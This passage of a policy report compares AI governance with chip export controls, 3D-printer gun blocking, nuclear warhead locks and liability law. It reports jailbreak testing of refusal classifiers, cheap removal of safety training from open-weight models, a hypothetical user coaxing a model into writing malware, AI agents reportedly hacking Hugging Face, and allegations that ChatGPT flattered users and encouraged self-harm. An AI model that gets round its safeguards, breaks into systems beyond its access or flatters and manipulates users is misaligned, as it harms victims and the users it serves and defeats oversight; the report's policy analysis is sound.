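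Prosecutors have already proved smuggling in smaller cases. In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with an invented brand name. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that chips have also reached universities the US government had specifically barred.

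Estimates of the total smuggled are much less certain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That much power could run about a million H100s, including their servers and cooling. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more servers by value arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there. Much of this gap doesn't indicate smuggling, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it was shipped, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that need no licence. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many contain AI chips. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it isn't enough to determine the amount.

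Chips are easier to smuggle than an 11-metre propeller mill, and Lind and Mastanduno note that a dealer can fit some in a shoebox. But each smuggled chip does less damage. The machines in Leningrad could cut propellers for decades, and every Soviet factory could copy a stolen design. A smuggled chip adds only its own computing power and will be out of date within a few years. To supply a frontier developer, smugglers have to keep moving tens of thousands of chips, so export controls can help even if some chips get through.

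### How thresholds age

The United States already restricted computer exports by speed in the 1990s, measuring it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporting a computer to China or Russia required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers. Ordinary computers soon approached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for home and office use, as a machine the US government classed as a weapon. In 2000 Japan briefly restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2.

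The US government kept raising the limit. By 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS for both military and civilian buyers, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers. By then buyers could also connect ordinary computers to do a supercomputer's work, so officials could no longer learn much from the speed of a single machine. The government replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006.

The chip threshold is becoming outdated in the same way. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300 and needed a licence for export to China from 2023. Nvidia made a slightly slower version to get under the threshold of 4,800. If the threshold stays the same, more consumer products will exceed it each year, and officials will spend more of their time on gaming hardware.

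Machine-tool thresholds go out of date more slowly than chip thresholds. The NSG still measures accuracy by a 1988 standard. Manufacturers have improved their machines since then, but a centrifuge rotor still needs about the same precision, so a limit based on the rotor stays useful. A chip threshold can't be based on a fixed requirement in the same way, because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

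Officials therefore have to decide what a chip threshold is for. If they want to keep China a few years behind, the threshold should rise as American chips improve, because only the gap matters. But if they want to stop anyone from building a model that can design a pathogen, it should fall as training gets more efficient. The January decision on the H200 makes sense only for the first purpose, and only if the H200 is far enough behind Nvidia's best chip. American officials often cite both purposes for the same rule.

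### Are the controls slowing China?

The best evidence that chip controls slow Chinese AI is how much Chinese companies will do to get around them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This reflects badly on enforcement, but it also means that, four years after the controls began, China's own chips and its legal imports together supply only a little more than half. Chinese companies would have no reason to evade the controls if domestic chips were good enough and plentiful enough.

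Prices suggest the same thing. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November. Nvidia had also told partners renting out its chips abroad to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Both happened before the new rule took effect, so chips are probably scarcer now.

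Lind and Mastanduno argue that the scarcity may be making China stronger. Huawei, which the United States cut off from advanced chips, is building a research centre with 30,000 staff to develop the machines that make them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with older equipment that it was still allowed to buy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that rivalled leading American ones despite using fewer and weaker chips.

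DeepSeek is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the first threshold. This suggests that officials set the 2022 threshold badly, but it is little evidence of what a stricter one would have done. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The company also published many of its efficiency methods, so American developers could use them on far more chips.

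China would have tried to replace American chips anyway. It set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Still, the controls do help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those customers pay for research and find faults in early products. The full benefit will take years to appear, whereas a chip shortage hurts immediately.

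So the controls are probably slowing Chinese AI now, but they may also be helping China build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends heavily on timing. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI within a few years should value the delay more than the lost market, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades, as Lind and Mastanduno do, has more reason to worry about Huawei. Washington now allows some H200 sales to China, which gives Chinese chipmakers more competition, but it is also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which gives those chipmakers more customers.

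## Restrictions built into the device: 3D printers, warhead locks and AI models

Export officials can stop a machine tool from leaving the country, but once it has left they have little control over what its owner makes. Some lawmakers want restrictions built into machines, so that they block certain jobs whoever is using them. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that may require 3D printers to block gun-making. The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. How well a built-in restriction works depends mostly on who controls the device afterwards.

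### Guns without serial numbers

A 3D printer follows a digital design to build an object in thin layers, usually of melted plastic. The cheaper ones cost a few hundred dollars, and most people use them for things like toys and spare parts, but a few use them to make guns. Factories have to mark each gun with a serial number. A gun made at home, which Americans call a "ghost gun", usually has none, and its owner hasn't gone through a dealer's background check, so police who find one at a crime scene have little to trace.

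Police across the United States submitted about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). These figures do not separate printed guns from those milled or assembled from kits. Police probably got better at recognising and reporting home-made guns in those years, so the real increase may have been smaller.

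Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's law, counts printed guns separately. It found that police recoveries of them rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, a figure quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The increase is so large partly because police had found very few in 2020. Several of the individual cases Everytown describes involve teenagers, including one in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom.

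Making a gun this way without a state manufacturer's licence was already a crime in California (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 1089*, 2023). The new laws instead apply to the machine.

### What New York and California require

Both states would require software to check every design before the machine starts and block any job that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. It is not yet clear whether this can be done, so each state made the requirement conditional on experts finding that it can.

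New York passed its law in May as part of the state budget. Under its terms, set out in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), officials have 90 days to convene a working group, which then has a year to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to write the rules. The ban on selling machines without blocking technology starts a year after that, so the process could take three years. If the working group decides that blocking isn't feasible, there will be no rules unless it later changes its mind. The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for companies that develop the software.

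California's bill originally had fixed deadlines, but legislators removed them in August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker version on September 26. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the blocking requirement depends on whether ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice has to check every three months whether ASTM has done so. If it has, the department gets up to two years to write rules, and sellers have to comply a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

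| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers only |
| What the machine must block | Guns, their major parts, unfinished frames and machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who judges feasibility first | A working group set up by the state | ASTM, then the Department of Justice |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only to make film and theatre props |
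| Start, if officials use all their time | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 or later |

New York's law covers lathes and milling machines, and exempts only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). If the Zaisers had run their two businesses in New York, their gun-parts company might have been able to buy an unrestricted lathe, while their bone-screw company would have needed one that checked for guns. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) had complained about a draft with no exemptions, and called it absurd to include cutting machines that cost tens of thousands of dollars and mostly go to manufacturers. Legislators then added the exemption for gunsmiths, but none for carmakers or hospitals.

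Californians can keep the printers they already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026). The June draft also exempted private sales of older printers, but the final law doesn't, so once the duty begins, an owner could break the law by selling an old printer to a neighbour.

### Recognising a gun part by its shape

The instructions a 3D printer receives are a long list of small movements, such as moving the nozzle from one point to another while pushing out plastic, as EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains. The list can take more than 170,000 lines for a simple rectangular part, and it doesn't include the object's name or purpose. Blocking software therefore has to work out the finished shape, either from these movements or from the original design, and compare it with known gun parts.

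But guns consist of ordinary mechanical parts. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, points out that even expensive engineering software can't determine whether a spring is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. The switch for a gun's safety catch looks a lot like the switch for a door. Parts of quite different shapes can also do the same job in a gun.

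3D printer software that blocks only very close matches to known gun parts will miss parts with an unfamiliar design. If its developers loosen the match to catch more of them, it will also block hinges and brackets. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but it can't eliminate them by checking shape alone, because identical pieces of plastic may have different uses.

Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, told ABC News that the technology is mature and ready for this problem. That may be true of finding similar parts, but deciding whether a similar part belongs to a gun is harder. In an early experiment, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) trained a neural network to sort images of objects into ten classes, four of them guns, and the network misclassified 1.84% of the images. If a printer raised false alarms at that rate, someone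 who printed 200 harmless objects a year would be wrongly stopped about four times. Real printers would also have to handle any object someone might design, which is much harder than choosing among ten classes.

Supporters of print blocking often mention paper printers and copiers, many of which refuse to reproduce banknotes. Banknotes are much easier to recognise than gun parts. All notes of one type look the same, and central banks add patterns that machines can detect, which gun designers have no reason to do.

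### Who controls the printer

Weinberg identifies another, more important difference from paper printers. A few companies make most paper printers, and they work hard to stop customers from modifying them. Desktop 3D printers grew out of open-source projects, and their owners expect to be able to change the software. A manufacturer that installs a gun check at the factory therefore can't ensure that owners will leave it in place.

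The manufacturer could keep more control by making its printers work only with its own software. Much of EFF's opposition is to this arrangement, which would tie owners to one company that might scan everything they print, including a business's unreleased designs. Small developers of free software might be unable to meet the standard. EFF also worries that officials could later use the same system to block lawful designs. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares print blocking to copy protection for films and music, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one thing.

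Gun owners object for other reasons. The California Rifle & Pistol Association told the Senate committee that criminals would ignore the requirement while hobbyists and small firms paid for it, and that it would violate the right to bear arms. The committee's staff thought the right-to-bear-arms argument was weak, because the bill regulated the sale of machines, not guns. They were less sure how a free-speech challenge would fare, since American courts disagree about when computer code counts as speech. A law that required AI models to refuse certain questions would probably face a stronger free-speech challenge, because a model's answers are words that people read.

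Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said that the association backs the laws but that "it's not going to work". Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible. This seems too confident. California's law requires software to check each design but doesn't require the check to always be right, so ASTM could write a standard that accepts some errors.

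An error-prone check could still do some good. The teenager in San Jose may not have been an engineer, and a printer that blocked the job might have stopped someone like him. The same argument applies to California's 2022 restriction on small gun-making mills. But this benefit lasts only while unskilled people can't easily get help from skilled ones, and printing enthusiasts share a great deal online.

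The June draft would have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, but legislators dropped that clause too. The final law therefore applies to printer sales but does nothing new to keep the restriction working afterwards. Illegal gun-making remains a crime, so for owners, California still mostly regulates the use rather than the tool.

### Codes on nuclear weapons

The most successful built-in restriction is the lock on nuclear warheads, which nobody can buy. By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and some allied aircraft stood ready to take off with American bombs on board. Members of Congress who visited the bases found very few American guards. They worried that an ally, or one reckless officer, could use a bomb without the president's permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

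These locks, called permissive action links, are built into the weapon's internal workings. Nobody can arm the weapon without a code, which commanders keep elsewhere and release with the order to use the weapon. Later versions also stop accepting codes after too many wrong attempts.

Warhead locks have advantages that restrictions on 3D printers lack. The United States has a few thousand warheads, whereas Decker estimates that there are more than three million 3D printers in the world. The government owns all the warheads, guards them constantly, and takes them back for maintenance, when it can replace old locks with better ones. A thief who got past the guards would still need time to bypass the lock while soldiers searched for the weapon, whereas someone altering a printer at home can take as long as he likes.

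Even here, the lock works only if the people in charge of the weapon want it to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's land-based nuclear missiles, kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s because it feared that codes would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the officers the lock was meant to restrain had made it useless for years.

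Some people have proposed "permissive action links for AI", but rival countries may not readily share such locks, even though they help prevent accidents and unauthorised use. A 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, as Hatz summarises it, examined cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia or China, and others in which such cooperation failed. The outcome depended mainly on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Recommending a lock to a rival reveals very little, but helping it install an advanced one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, and each side may learn secrets about the other's weapons.

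The country receiving help can be just as suspicious. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States paid for equipment and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared any American technology in their warheads might include a secret switch to disable them.

An AI company in China would have similar doubts about a control system from the United States. Simple advice, such as keeping a way to shut a model down, should be easy to share. A refusal system for a particular model is more complex, because its builders have to know what the model can do and where it fails. Rivals need this kind of help most when they don't trust each other, but Ding's findings suggest that they will share it only after they have built up some trust.

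### Models that refuse

AI developers use two main kinds of built-in restriction. They train the model on examples of requests it should decline. Many also run a separate program, called a classifier, that reads the user's request and the model's answer and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. A classifier has an advantage over a printer's shape check, because people who ask for help in words often reveal what they want it for.

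The published error rates have improved quickly. In January 2025 Anthropic described classifiers designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When its researchers tested 10,000 computer-written attempts to get forbidden answers, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

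A year later Anthropic reported on a new version that wrongly refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests and added far less to the cost. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. This is a very good result, but one weakness may be enough if whoever finds it tells others before the company acts.

The low rate of wrongful refusals is also an average over all users. Most people never ask about anything close to a weapon, so they almost never trigger the filter, but a scientist who studies dangerous viruses might trigger it every day. The investigators at Hugging Face reportedly had the same problem in computer security.

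Outside testers have found that the restrictions are getting stronger. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways to defeat the protections of every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting biological weapons advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Needing seven hours would put off many amateurs and gives the company more time to notice the attempt, though it is not long for a determined expert.

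The company can use that time only because the model runs on the company's servers. The company can see the failed attempts, close the account, and install a better classifier for every user the same evening. A hosted model resembles a warhead in a guarded bunker because the user never has the device and so can't work on it in private.

An open-weight model is more like a 3D printer. Its training to refuse is stored in the weights, and the user has a copy that he can change. A separate classifier runs only if the user chooses to run it. After researchers showed how cheaply they could strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, Meta could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded. An error rate measured by the developer applies to an open-weight model only if users don't change it, and the people the restriction was meant to stop are the most likely to change it.

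### Leaving a capability out

Some restrictions work without any control after the sale. A milling machine accurate to 30 micrometres can't make a part that needs an accuracy of 5 micrometres, so the manufacturer doesn't have to monitor its use and the buyer has no lock to remove.

Researchers have tried something similar with open-weight models. In August 2025 a team that included the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models did about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models with refusal training did, through as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject.

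This is the most promising kind of built-in restriction for open-weight models, and Thinking Machines Lab's research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence has a similar aim. But the 2025 models were tiny compared with today's frontier models. A much more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry. Developers would then have to remove more, and at some point the model would stop being useful to people designing vaccines. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because finding a software flaw takes nearly the same skill as fixing it.

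### Keeping control after the sale

When a device can do something and only a built-in restriction prevents it, someone other than the user has to keep control of the device. The American government keeps control of its warheads by never selling them. A company that hosts an AI model keeps the model and sells its answers. Printer makers sell the whole machine, which is why New York's and California's laws are the hardest to make work.

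The military systems that Anthropic had no access to are an in-between case. Any refusals that came from Claude's training would still have worked there, but Anthropic couldn't install a new classifier by itself. A regulator who requires built-in restrictions should therefore consider where the model runs as well as whether the developer keeps its weights secret.

A developer could keep some control over a device it sells by including a way to update or disable it remotely. The owner then has to trust the developer and every government that can pressure it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia said the chips had no such feature. If American law required one, officials could do more about smuggled chips, but foreign customers would have a good reason to buy from Huawei.

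## Liability: gun makers, toolmakers and nuclear operators

Whatever restrictions a company builds into its product, some users will get around them and hurt people. The victims can sue the user, but an individual who shuts down a hospital's computers probably can't pay for the damage. Liability law decides whether the company has to pay instead. American law protects gun makers from most such claims, makes toolmakers pay for defects, and makes nuclear operators pay for accidents up to a limit.

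### Gun makers

In the late 1990s about 30 American cities and counties sued gun companies over the costs of gun violence. Congress responded in October 2005 with the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (U.S. Code, 2022), which bars suits against makers and sellers over harm from criminal misuse of their guns. It also required courts to dismiss suits already under way.

The act has six exceptions:

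- Victims can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime.
- They can sue a seller who gave a gun to an obviously dangerous person, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence.
- They can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count it.
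- Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- Victims can sue over a defect in the gun, unless someone fired it deliberately in a crime.
- The US attorney general can enforce federal gun laws.

Most of the big cases depend on the third exception. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, some of the victims' families argued that Remington's advertising for the rifle he used broke Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. The state's supreme court let the case proceed, and Remington's insurers settled it for $73 million in 2022.

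Mexico used the same exception in a larger case against seven American gun makers and a distributor. It argued that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers who armed Mexican drug cartels. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, but on June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had shown at most that the companies knew some dealers broke the law and did little to stop them.

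The ruling leaves the exceptions in place (Just Security, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*). Everytown Law (2026), which sues gun companies, publishes a manual for other lawyers and says that plaintiffs "can and do win". A June 2026 draft bill from Senator Curtis's office, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would make winning harder by widening the immunity and again ordering courts to dismiss pending cases.

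### Toolmakers

A company that makes lathes or saws is subject to ordinary product liability, with no special immunity, and pays if a defect injures someone. The defect can be a manufacturing mistake in one machine, a dangerous design, or a missing warning. To prove a design defect, the victim usually has to show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.

Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw in 2005. The saw worked as its maker intended. But an inventor had already developed a mechanism that stops the blade when it touches skin, and Osorio's lawyers argued that a saw without one was defective. A jury awarded him $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2011. A company can therefore be liable even when the user was careless, if it should have expected the carelessness.

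Victims rarely win lawsuits against toolmakers over what a buyer made with the tool. When a buyer uses a lathe to make an illegal gun barrel, the lathe isn't defective, and courts usually treat the buyer's crime as the cause of any shooting that follows. The maker of a sound component also isn't normally liable for a dangerous product that another company builds around it, unless the component maker played a substantial part in designing that product. The motor maker in Andrew Ng's argument against SB 1047 would therefore be fairly safe from liability under existing law.

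### Nuclear operators

In the 1950s, power companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and no insurer would cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 guaranteed some money for victims and limited what the companies would have to pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025.

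| Layer | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Another 5%, or about $750 million |
| Above about $16 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides money | None set |

The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, which can be at a competitor's plant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. The act doesn't specify where Congress would find money above the limit.

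The law also "channels" liability towards the operator. The operator's coverage protects its suppliers too, so victims don't have to work out whether a valve maker or a builder was at fault. Many other countries go further and allow suits only against the operator. In the most serious accidents, American operators give up the defence that they were careful, so victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses.

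The largest payout so far, about $71 million, followed the accident at Three Mile Island, so no claims have reached the upper layers. A worse accident could easily exceed them. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid well over $60 billion in compensation since 2011. Japanese law put no limit on the operator's liability, but it could not have paid that much without a government rescue.

### One cyberattack under three laws

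Suppose a user named Leo persuades a hosted AI model to write malicious software despite its refusals. The software spreads to hospitals, shipping companies and factories, and causes $20 billion in losses. Leo has $50,000, and the developer could pay $8 billion before going bankrupt.

| | Gun law | Tool law | Nuclear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the victims sue? | Leo, and the developer only under an exception | Leo and the developer | The developer, whose coverage also protects its suppliers |
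| What must they prove against the developer? | For example, that it knowingly broke a sales or marketing law and so caused the attack | That the model was defective and the defect caused their losses | That the model caused their losses |
| How much could the developer's side pay? | Usually nothing | Up to $8 billion | About $16 billion, from insurance and the other developers |
| Who bears the rest? | The victims, almost $20 billion | The victims, at least $12 billion | The victims, nearly $4 billion, unless Congress helps |

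Gun law would protect the developer even if it knew that some of its customers were criminals. After the Mexico ruling, victims would probably need evidence that the developer had deliberately helped Leo, or had knowingly misled customers about its safety measures in a way that led to the attack.

Tool law looks much better for the victims, but they would still have a hard case. They could argue that a classifier used by a competitor would have stopped Leo, much as a better saw would have stopped the blade. The developer would reply that Leo's crime caused the losses. Most of the losses would be lost income, and American courts generally don't let strangers recover purely financial losses through product liability. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue a hacker, but it expressly rules out suits under it for negligent software design. The $8 billion is therefore the most the victims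 could recover, and they would probably recover far less.

The nuclear figures also overstate what a similar scheme would raise for AI, because the AI industry has no equivalent of 95 reactors. If ten developers joined a scheme with the same limits, it would provide $500 million plus ten payments of $158 million, or about $2 billion. To reach $16 billion, each would have to promise around $1.5 billion, partly to cover its rivals' mistakes, though this would give the developers a strong reason to watch one another.

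### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article.

The eight states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that their demands include changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer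 can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

These suits rely on consumer-protection law, as the Sandy Hook families did. A state usually has to show that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Such suits can also be expensive for companies, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. But consumer-protection law fits Leo's attack poorly, because the hospitals were not OpenAI's customers and probably never relied on anything the company told the public.

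Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of suits against OpenAI, and some suits against other companies rely on product liability. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let the case proceed because a chatbot app could be a product and the claims were about its design rather than its ideas. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury. The suit also concerned harm to a user, the kind of harm that product liability handles best.

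Courts will have more trouble when an AI agent causes harm without a guilty user. The federal hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, discusses how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and explains that such knowledge is hard to prove when no employee told the agent to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that this defence weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen several can't say it didn't know they could happen. That argument would be reasonable in a negligence case. In a criminal case, knowing that agents sometimes break into computers still falls short of knowing about a particular break-in, just as general knowledge was not enough to make gun makers accomplices.

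### Bills to extend or limit liability

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that current law is adequate. He warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable.

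Several bills would fill that gap, and they differ mainly in how careful a developer has to be to avoid paying. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The developer in Leo's case could defend itself under Hawley and Murphy's bill by showing that its classifiers were as good as anyone's, but that would not be a defence under Trahan's.

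The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI in general. It would let individuals and state attorneys general sue over defective design or missing warnings. A company that deploys someone else's model could also be liable for modifying or misusing it, but could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

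Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. Developers would have to publish certain information about how those models work, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless. This protection is narrower than the gun makers' immunity and depends on disclosure, though it would do little to help a hospital that Leo attacked.

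Congress could also limit state law. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on the suits against OpenAI would depend on the wording, since they rest on consumer laws that cover every industry. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November and will soon control them, are preparing bills that include company liability.

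### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes the most detailed case for copying the nuclear scheme. The proposed scheme would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer of the frontier model would be liable, whether or not it was careless, and its liability would be capped. It would also have to buy insurance.

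Trout wants developers to pay regardless of fault because they are in the best position to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, adds that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. Its model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Trout supports the cap and making a single party liable because they keep premiums affordable.

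Insurance matters because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a $15 million filter would reduce the annual chance of a $20 billion attack like Leo's by 0.1 percentage points. The filter prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a developer that would go bankrupt at $8 billion avoids only $8 million in expected payments, so it saves money by leaving the filter out. An insurer that had to cover the full loss could charge that developer a higher premium every year it went without the filter.

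Trout adds that the developers who most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they move fastest. An insurance premium makes them pay for the risk even if they don't believe in it. Insurers would also want to inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers do. Trout presents this as an addition to regulation, not a replacement.

Trout answers the objection that a cap lets developers off lightly by pointing out that bankruptcy already caps what they can pay. A legal cap set well above that, with compulsory insurance, would therefore be an improvement, Trout argues. Fukushima supports this, since the operator had unlimited liability but limited money. The argument is much weaker for a company like Google, which could pay far more than $16 billion, so a cap at the nuclear level would greatly reduce its liability.

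Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. A cap high enough to matter to the richest developers would also be hard to insure. Private insurers cover each nuclear reactor site for $500 million, after more than 60 years with very few large claims. For a $200 billion cap, they would have to offer 400 times as much for a technology they understand far less well. Trout expects the government to cover what insurers can't, which would leave taxpayers with most of the risk.

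Insurers would also have to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over how to define an "AI incident" and how much coverage each kind needs. A radiation release comes from a known plant, but Leo's attack might combine an AI model with stolen passwords and a flaw that the hospital never fixed. The insurer would have an incentive to argue that the model played only a small part.

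*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws its analogy from nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. This is a good reply to critics who say that AI is nothing like a bomb, and it removes the objections about arms races. However, the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control it the way a power company controls its reactor. If only the developer were liable, people who modified and ran the model would have less reason to be careful.

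### Careful developers or fewer models

Supporters argue that liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers before they release a model (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Critics such as Jeremy Howard fear that nobody will be able to afford to release a general-purpose model, or at least its weights. Both can be right, because a company can reduce its risk by making a product safer or by not selling it.

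American companies shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits for much of the fall, though recessions and fuel prices also hurt them. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers over planes more than 18 years old, and production partly recovered. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that a plane became about 14% less likely to have an accident once its maker's liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

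This finding counts against the idea that making manufacturers pay always improves safety. But pilots have a strong reason to avoid crashing, whereas Leo wanted to do harm, so giving the developer immunity would not make him more careful. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against liability for accidents that users can prevent than against liability for attacks that only the developer can stop.

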